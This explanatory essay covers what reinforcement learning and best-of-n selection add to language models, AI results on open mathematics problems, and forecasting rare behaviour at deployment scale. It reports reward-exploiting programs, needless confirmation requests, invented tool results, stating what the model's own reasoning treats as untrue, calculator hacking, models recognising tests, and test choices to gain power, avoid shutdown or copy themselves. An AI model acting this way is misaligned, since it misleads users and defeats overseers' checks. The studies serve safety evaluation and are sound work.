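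Some of these changes would occur even if training had no effect. A problem that both models solve once in 4,096 tries on average has a 23% chance of counting as a gain and a 23% chance of counting as a loss. The difference between 8 gains and 23 losses is hard to attribute to luck, but the 16 gains and 23 losses for a second 14-billion-parameter model could easily be due to chance. Every model the study reports had more total losses than gains.

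Longer training worsened the imbalance between problems gained and problems lost for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 675 olympiad problems, with 256 samples each, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 training steps. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

The opposing case began with *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that earlier studies had concentrated on mathematics, where the starting models may already have had too much training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and reported large gains in coverage on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi co-wrote both *ProRL* and *The Invisible Leash*.

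Wu and colleagues sampled ProRL and its starting model on these puzzles, in some cases up to 16,384 times. The table gives the starting model's coverage and then ProRL's:

| Task | 1 sample | 256 samples | Most samples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice questions | 0% → 18% | 36% → 100% | 100% → 100% (8,192) |
| Coloring a 20-point graph | 0% → 88% | 29% → 100% | 90% → 100% (4,096) |
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 1% → 4% | 40% → 57% | 57% → 68% (2,048) |
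| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% → 10% | 21% → 33% | 35% → 49% (16,384) |

On the dice questions, the trained model's coverage was 64 points higher than the starting model's at 256 samples, but that gain had vanished by 8,192. On Boxnet, the gap kept growing with more samples, and ProRL solved more problems with 1,024 samples than its starting model did with 16,384. The starting model might still catch up at some larger number, but few people could draw enough samples to check. On three other tasks, including questions about family relationships, the trained model ended with lower coverage than the starting model.

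After training, a model can also seem to have gained a new ability when it has only learned a format. Reasoning Gym's checkers require answers in a fixed form, and the starting model often gave a correct answer in the wrong one. Wu and colleagues converted such answers before grading, for instance by putting spaces between digits, so that learning the format would not count as learning to solve the problem.

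### Improvement from a model's own verdicts

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, removed the verifier. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A post-trained Gemma model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer repeatedly. Preference tuning then pushed the model toward the answers it had judged correct.

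The model's accuracy with one sample rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds. Coverage with 32 samples barely changed, going from 78.0% to 77.4% after the first round and 78.8% after the third. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model mostly became more likely to give answers it could already find. This is expected when all the information comes from the model itself. The experiment is weaker evidence about training with a reliable checker, and 32 samples are too few to reveal a change in solutions that appear once in 1,000 tries.

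Sharpening is probably not the whole story, though, since power sampling fell short of reinforcement learning on AIME in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*.

### From zero to every problem

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that the starting model could not do at all. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. A program removes colored symbols from the front of a robot's tape, adds others to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. In one family of problems, the program has to accept the robots whose tapes contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

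A post-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. After staged training, its coverage was 100%. The 100 test problems were separate from the 742 training problems, so the model had learned a method that worked on new patterns.

By the rule of three, 128 failures on a single problem still allow a success rate of up to 2.3%. If all 100 test problems failed 128 times each, their average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,300. Training draws far more than these 12,800 samples. Each step sampled 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 problems, so a success rate of 1 in 4,300 would produce a working program every five or six steps on average.

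Training with only a pass/fail reward made no progress, which suggests that the true rate was well below this limit. We can't tell from the experiment whether it was, say, one in a million or one in 10¹⁵. Searching the starting model's samples might succeed at the first rate but would be hopeless at the second.

### What partial credit added

The staged training began with about 100 steps in which the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed. Even then, fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then switched to the pass/fail reward. The rate of complete passes stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Even a rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 working programs over those 450 steps, enough for the pass/fail reward to reinforce.

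Partial credit matters because a pass/fail result on a very hard problem gives almost no information. If one program in 10,000 passes, learning whether a program passed provides 0.0015 bits on average, compared with one bit if half of all programs pass.

Suppose a working program needs three ideas, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using each one. Only one program in a billion contains all three, so a search over the 345,600 programs sampled in 450 training steps would almost certainly find none. If the tests reward each idea separately, a few thousand programs will include several with the first idea. Training can make that idea common, then do the same for the second and the third. The factor-of-n bound applies to each of these rounds of selection, not to the whole run.

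In this example, ordinary sampling from the starting model would find each idea but not the combination. Training therefore took the model beyond what any feasible search over the starting model would find, though the starting model gave the required outputs nonzero probability. The people who wrote the tests deserve part of the credit, because the tests showed which failures were promising.

The recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed but no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues also tried training on easier families first. Practice on recognizing patterns such as repeated color sequences led to success on the target problems, but practice on an equally difficult family, in which the colors stood for binary numbers, did not.

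Sun and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After separately learning skills such as simulating moving containers and gravity, it passed 60–70% of problems that combined two of these skills, up from near zero. But it almost never solved problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognizing a perfectly periodic path. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen existing abilities or discover new ones, depending on the rewards, the tasks and the training recipe.

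### Searching from a distribution that reward has moved

Most people who sample from current systems use models that have had this kind of training. On the graph-coloring task, one sample from ProRL solves 88% of the problems, about as many as its starting model solves with 4,096 samples. The factor-of-n bound still holds for a search over ProRL's samples, but p is the trained model's probability, so a small search can return outputs that required thousands of samples from the starting model.

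ProRL's starting model was already some way from human text because it had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. An output can therefore be typical of a trained model even if a person would almost never write it. Detecting this requires a comparison with a base model as well as surprisal under the trained model, and even a base model only estimates what people write.

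Davidad's argument for filtering a model's samples relies on the link in human writing between sounding careful and being right. If reinforcement learning has already weakened that link, the argument is weaker too, because filtering the trained model's samples will not restore it. A quantilizer has the same problem, because its bound on expected harm is only reassuring if the base distribution is safe.

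Training can also make a search less varied. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per mathematics problem from ProRL and its starting model. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, but the variety of final answers fell from the equivalent of about 3.7 equally common answers to about 1.9. Extra samples from the trained model are therefore more likely to repeat an earlier answer.

Reward makes any output that passes the check more likely, including outputs that pass without solving the problem. Suppose a starting model writes a program that exploits a flaw in the tests once in 10,000 attempts and a correct program once in 100,000. Ideal reweighting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so about 91% of the trained model's passing programs will be exploits. Exploits that would have turned up only in a large search before training may become the model's most common answer, and filtering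 more samples with the same tests will not change the ratio of exploits to correct programs.

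## Whether selection from a human-trained model can give superhuman solutions

A base model learns to predict human writing, so it may seem that its samples can't be better than the best human work. If so, a search might find the rare sample that reads like a great mathematician's, but drawing more samples would never produce anything better.

"Superhuman" can mean outperforming everyone whose work the model learned from, which is a modest feat if those people were beginners, or solving a problem that nobody has ever solved. A chess experiment shows that pure imitation can achieve the first. Most of the evidence for the second comes from systems that used much more than imitation.

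### Averaging out individual mistakes

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained to imitate human chess players can outplay them. The researchers trained small transformers on games from the site Lichess. Each model's training games came only from players rated at most 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or board positions. Each model played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

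At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93% of the points. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1,500 never did.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. At temperature 1, an ideal imitator reproduces the mixture of all the players, so its average result equals theirs and cannot exceed the best player's. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six blunders. Sampling at temperature 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, while sampling near temperature zero finds it every time. The effect builds up over a game. A player who blunders at random on 5% of moves gets through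 40 moves without a blunder only 13% of the time, but a model that always plays this player's usual move never blunders.

The vote fails when players share a mistake. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the model at low temperature falls into it every time, just as a vote among sampled answers settles on a common wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model failed. A 1,000-rated player may play like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1,500-rated player does not play like a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500-capped games were the least varied of the three sets. This evidence is indirect because most middle-game positions occur only once in the data, so the researchers could not measure variety there.

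Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. At the lower temperature, the 1,000-capped model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1.

The model improves by playing the most typical move each time, though a whole game of such moves is rare in the data, just as 100 heads in a row is rare even with a coin biased toward heads. The improved models were still slightly weaker than Stockfish at level 1, rated about 1,550, which puts them far below the best human players. Zhang and colleagues say their findings offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

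### New combinations of ordinary steps

A solution can be new even if every step is ordinary. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, its chance of producing a correct 20-step proof is about one in a million. If 1,000 mathematicians with the same odds at each step had each made ten independent attempts, the chance that any of them had found the proof would be about 1%. A search over a million of the model's samples with a reliable checker would have a 61% chance of finding it.

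The search beats the mathematicians here only because it makes more attempts. It soon runs out of reach if the proof is longer or needs an unusual idea:

| Proof | Probability per sample | Chance of finding it in a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 1/2 each | 1 in a million | 61% |
| 40 steps at 1/2 each | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 19 steps at 1/2 and one step at 1 in a million | 1 in 520 billion | 1 in 520,000 |

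Selecting after every step would help little here, because a proof checker confirms only that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't lead to a proof.

Mathematicians also learn from failed attempts and from one another, so 10,000 human attempts are worth more than 10,000 independent samples. A famous problem that many people have failed to solve is therefore probably hard for a model that works as they do. A neglected problem may have stayed open only because few people tried it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that many of the problems AI has solved from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

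Adamczewski and Bloom add that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small, overlooked change to known methods may solve even a famously difficult problem. Experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. An unprecedented proof is therefore weak evidence that a model has gone beyond the ideas in its training data.

### A million samples and a checker

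In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each programming contest problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. It grouped the rest by their behavior on further inputs and submitted ten. In simulated contests with more than 5,000 entrants, its average ranking was within the top 54%. Selecting from up to a million samples therefore brought a model trained on human code to about the level of the median competitor.

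In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch looked for large sets of points, on an eight-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs to build such sets, and a computer ran each program and measured the set it built. FunSearch put the best programs into the prompt for the next round. After about a million samples, it had found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

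The researchers had not trained the model on this problem, so post-training on the task cannot explain the result. But they wrote the outer program and left the model only the part that decides which point to add next. Each round also started from the previous winners, so the search selected repeatedly and its base distribution kept changing. The result shows that a model, feedback and a checker that takes little compute can together beat the best human result on a well-chosen problem. It doesn't show how often a million independent samples from the first prompt would have beaten it.

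### Asking for more skill than the data contain

Asking for the work of a strong mathematician can shift the model from average writing toward expert writing. Asking for the work of someone better than any mathematician in history is different, because the training text contains no proofs by such a person. It does contain many claims to brilliance, but most of them are false.

Suppose careful experts wrote five attempted proofs of an open conjecture for every one written by a crank, and cranks are 50 times as likely to open with "This revolutionary proof settles the question". By Bayes' rule, a proof with that opening is ten times as likely to be by a crank as by an expert. A model that has learned these patterns will continue that opening with worse mathematics. Even asking directly for genius may make the tone more confident without improving the mathematics.

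Numerical labels have a similar problem. A chess model whose training games listed the players' ratings could learn which moves go with a rating of 1,500. If no rating in the data exceeded 1,500, the training would not determine how the model responds to a prompt that lists a 2,500-rated player. The model might extend the trend from weaker to stronger players, or it might play like a 1,500-rated player whose rating was listed incorrectly.

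A verifier limits the damage from a bad prompt because it rejects false proofs, even those presented as brilliant, so the search loses only the samples. A person or a reward model that judges by tone might choose the crank's proof. Even when such a prompt does elicit greater skill, it may also elicit more skillful harm, the same trade-off that limits quantilizers.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

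FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark by the research organization Epoch AI, tests AI systems on questions with no known answer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

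GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch AI tested before its release, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it solved five problems in all:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
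| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra had already solved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but over budget, so the additional $200,000 or so added only two problems to the list. Some of that money was spent rerunning problems it had already solved.

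All ten attempts at problems 74 and 126 succeeded, each for less than $300, so solving them is typical behavior for Astra with these tools and does not look like a rare success selected from many failures. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six proofs for problem 74 and three among the four for problem 126.

Problem 74 concerns infinite networks whose finite parts are all nearly two-colorable, meaning that two colors are almost enough to give linked points different colors. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colors. Astra's disproof shows that three colors are enough if the finite parts are close enough to two-colorable. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary, which is consistent with the proof arranging ordinary steps in a new way, but nobody has measured how probable those steps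 were.

Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931. It asks how small the largest of n positive integers can be if no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, it was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

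Epoch AI's researchers also ran Astra on 56 of the unsolved problems two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. By the rule of three, Astra's average success rate per attempt on those problems is probably below 2%. Its rate on any single problem could be much higher, since even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 45%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions come from over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count doesn't show how many attempts the solutions took.

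Requiring a Lean proof may also hide some of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model could find the right argument but run out of money while formalizing it.

### Results without a denominator

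That 18-page proof was about the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

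In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of Astra on problems that had been open for at least a decade. It reports that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000, or $200 each. Searches over millions of long attempts would have cost far more. However, OpenAI selected these ten to publish, and eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company failed on other major problems and did not disclose how many.

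A checked proof is correct however many problems were tried, but without that number no one can estimate the model's success rate. Ten solutions out of 20 problems would mean that Astra routinely does research of this kind, while ten out of 5,000 would mean that the results came in large part from selecting among problems.

Choosing the question mattered in at least one case. One of the ten results settled a central question in group theory by proving that non-sofic groups exist. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi relays a claim that the earlier models Sol and Fable also proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people using those models had an advantage because they already knew that the question was worth asking and within a model's reach.

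Scientific American reported that experts who read the ten results found that two of the most exciting ones use ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This doesn't disprove the results, but it makes them look more like combinations of human work than advances beyond it.

### What independent checks establish

The most prominent claim so far is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

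This settles whether the proof is right, but not how much the model contributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version he already understood. Claude, Anthropic's model, then supplied key steps that he says he does not yet fully understand. The proof is new, and Alpöge might not have found some of its steps himself, but he pointed the search in the right direction.

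A formal checker verifies only the text it is given. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different route. The same article reports that OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, so outsiders cannot check it.

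### Selection, training and tools

Several things besides selection could explain Astra's results on open problems. In Epoch AI's test, the model worked on a single attempt for hours. It could compile Lean code, run a computer algebra system, hand tasks to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. Each attempt therefore already contained a long search in which later steps depended on what had failed before. The factor-of-n bound covers choosing among finished attempts. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three tries each, so choosing among those tries can have multiplied its chance of success by at most three.

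The model itself clearly mattered. The four other models had the same tools and budget, and each made one attempt at each of problems 74 and 126. All eight attempts failed, which would be unlikely if these models had success rates close to Astra's. The comparison doesn't show whether Astra's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a larger network or better pre-training. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that the model behind the unit-distance proof was a general one, not fine-tuned for mathematics, but this doesn't settle the question, because a general model can still have had a great deal of post-training.

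Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus shows more clearly what the search method adds. It resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and their variants, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom count as unambiguous resolutions of whole problems. The full system runs many agents in parallel, coordinated by an evolutionary algorithm, and uses a separate theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning. A much simpler agent, which only alternates between a language model's proposals and Lean's checks, also solved all nine, according to the Russian-language article *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), though it cost more on the hardest ones.

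So the language model and the checker were enough for those nine problems, and the elaborate search mainly saved money. The researchers reran the simple agent only on problems the full system had solved, so they could not have found problems that only the simple agent would solve. The simple agent also received Lean's error messages, which change the distribution from one proposal to the next.

Brown and colleagues came closest to testing a base model with only a verifier when they ran Gemma-2B on programming problems. The model had no tools or feedback, so the steep rise in its coverage came from selection alone. But people had already solved all of those problems, so the experiment could not show a superhuman result.

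A direct test would give a large base model the 68 Erdős statements, sample proofs independently and check each one in Lean. It would probably find no correct proofs with a feasible number of samples, and the failures would not show how rare a correct proof is. A first step that takes less compute would be to calculate the probability the base model assigns to each proof Astra found. This would give a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the problem per sample, but the bound would be very loose because the same argument can be written in a vast number of ways.

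## Large deployments as unplanned sampling

A search finds rare outputs by drawing thousands or millions of samples. A popular chatbot produces far more than that every day without anyone searching. Users sent ChatGPT about 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. By mid-2025 they sent about 2.5 billion a day, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

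The number of daily ChatGPT messages has probably grown since. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026. If each user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, users now send about 4.3 billion a day. Other companies' chatbots add to this. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives figures of about a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and more than a billion for Meta AI.

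### How often a rare output appears

Let p be the probability that the response to a randomly chosen message shows some behavior. Among N responses, the expected number of cases is Np. If the responses are independent, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At 2.5 billion responses a day, this gives:

| Probability per response | Expected cases per day | Chance of at least one that day | Expected cases per year |
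|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | nearly 100% | about 910,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 92% | about 910 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 0.9 |

A developer who tested 10,000 responses before release would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a billion responses, but users would probably run into it on the first day.

These figures treat ChatGPT as a single model, although it runs several, and p is an average over everything users type. A search may sample one prompt 10,000 times, while a deployment samples billions of mostly different prompts once each. The deployment therefore produces rare outputs of general kinds, such as threats or invented facts, but it isn't a large search on any particular problem. If 100 people a day ask for a proof that the model finds once in a million tries, a correct one will appear on average about once every 27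 years.

### Every output reaches someone

Best-of-n returns one output and discards the rest, but a deployment sends nearly every output to a user. Nothing selects the harmful outputs, so they appear at the rate the model produces them, and there is no shift in the distribution for the factor-of-n bound to limit.

A large deployment can still be as likely to release a harmful output as the worst kind of search. If one in a million of a model's answers is harmful, a million ordinary responses have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Best-of-n with a million draws and a scorer that always prefers harm has the same chance of returning one.

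Scale increases the effect of rare good outputs much less than that of rare bad ones. A user who receives a brilliant idea has to notice it and do something with it, and the next user gets an ordinary answer. But an AI agent that deletes the wrong files does damage whether or not anyone notices the mistake.

A model that stays close to trusted behavior can still do a lot of damage in total. If the average response causes one cent of harm, 2.5 billion responses a day cause $25 million of harm daily. A quantilizer's guarantee limits how much selection can raise the average harm per response, but the total also depends on the number of responses.

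### Three measures of risk at scale

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast such cases from small tests. Sampling one response per query shows only whether the behavior appeared, and a rare behavior almost never does. The elicitation probability is the chance that one response to a given query shows the behavior. It distinguishes a query that elicits the behavior once in 1,000 tries from one that elicits it once in a billion, even if neither does so during the test.

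They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any of the n queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior if the model answers each query once.

Suppose a deployment has 1,000 queries. One has an elicitation probability of 20%, and the other 999 have 0.01% each. The worst-query risk is 20%, the behavior frequency for a threshold of 10% is 0.1%, and the aggregate risk is about 28%. If the deployment instead had 30,000 queries at 0.01% each, the worst-query risk would be only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk would be 95%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behavior.

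### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The forecast relies on a regularity in the riskiest queries. As the number of queries grows, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks toward zero roughly as a power law, much as uneven difficulty produces power laws in coverage. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Turn each one into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
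3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test queries that scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of this share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the highest is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. A line through these two points predicts that every further tenfold increase will do the same:

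| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

No query in the test failed more than once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails once in 60 tries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many random values follows one of three families of curves, and Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. Under this assumption, every such line eventually reaches a probability close to 100%, so the method can't predict that a safeguard will hold indefinitely as people send more queries.

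### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a version of Claude trained to comply with all requests wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely two post-trained Claude models and their base models were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would reach among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the real maximum.

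The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues reported 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries largely determined the forecast for extreme ones. This simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-score method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

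The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average gap between the forecast and the true probability was below two percentage points. Even a tiny probability can matter over billions of queries.

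The method had a larger advantage on behavior frequency, which Jones and colleagues measured using the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence. Its forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of 2,000 or more. For aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 queries, its forecasts were off by a factor of about 20, and the simpler method's by about 300.

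The probability of one exact sentence understates the risk, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers containing the key word. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had worked more than half the time but one did at the larger scale, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This test comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, though an answer that contains the right word isn't necessarily useful to an attacker.

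### Misaligned actions without an attacker

Harm can occur at scale without hostile users. Jones and colleagues also generated about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions under these prompts. In each question, one choice was a misaligned action in which the model gained power, avoided shutdown, or copied itself or important information elsewhere.

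The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases where forecasts matter most, when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. When the methods combined the answers to ten questions at a time, they did about equally well.

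Jones and colleagues note that the questions were few and artificial, and that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely. The experiment gives stronger evidence that risk varies predictably across system prompts than that these models would seek power when deployed.

Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. In another experiment, a tester could generate many queries with a small model or fewer with a larger, more expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

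### How far the line can extend

The tests covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the sample. Forecasting one day of ChatGPT traffic from 1,000 queries means extending the line by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over to larger deployments, but they could not check this because it would take millions or billions of queries. In the budget experiment, the forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and the excess grew with the distance extrapolated.

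A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries are in the sample. One unusually effective query can tilt it, and a sample with no queries of the most dangerous kind may show the wrong trend. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when the highest elicitation probability seen so far can warn of how close the model is to a failure.

### Replaying past conversations

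OpenAI's approach starts from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure they call Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
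3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers did not replay all of them, because roughly 700,000 were GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates.

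The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), though a few errors can be roughly ten times larger. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
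|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method found a misbehavior in GPT-5.1 called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues retrospectively audited a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and conclude that their audit would have caught the problem before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They call the result limited evidence about the audit's sensitivity because it rests on one fairly common behavior.

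The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the rate to fall to a sixth of its previous level, but it tripled.

The simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those. These categories matter more, because a developer mainly needs warning of changes.

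Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in the sampling setup and how tools behaved. When they had GPT-5.4 continue its own past conversations, its rates still differed from the real ones. Without the differences between simulation and product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replaying real conversations also avoids the problem that a model may recognize ordinary tests and respond to them differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all examples from standard evaluations as tests. So a rate measured on obvious tests may come from contexts that rarely occur in use.

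### What a million conversations cannot show

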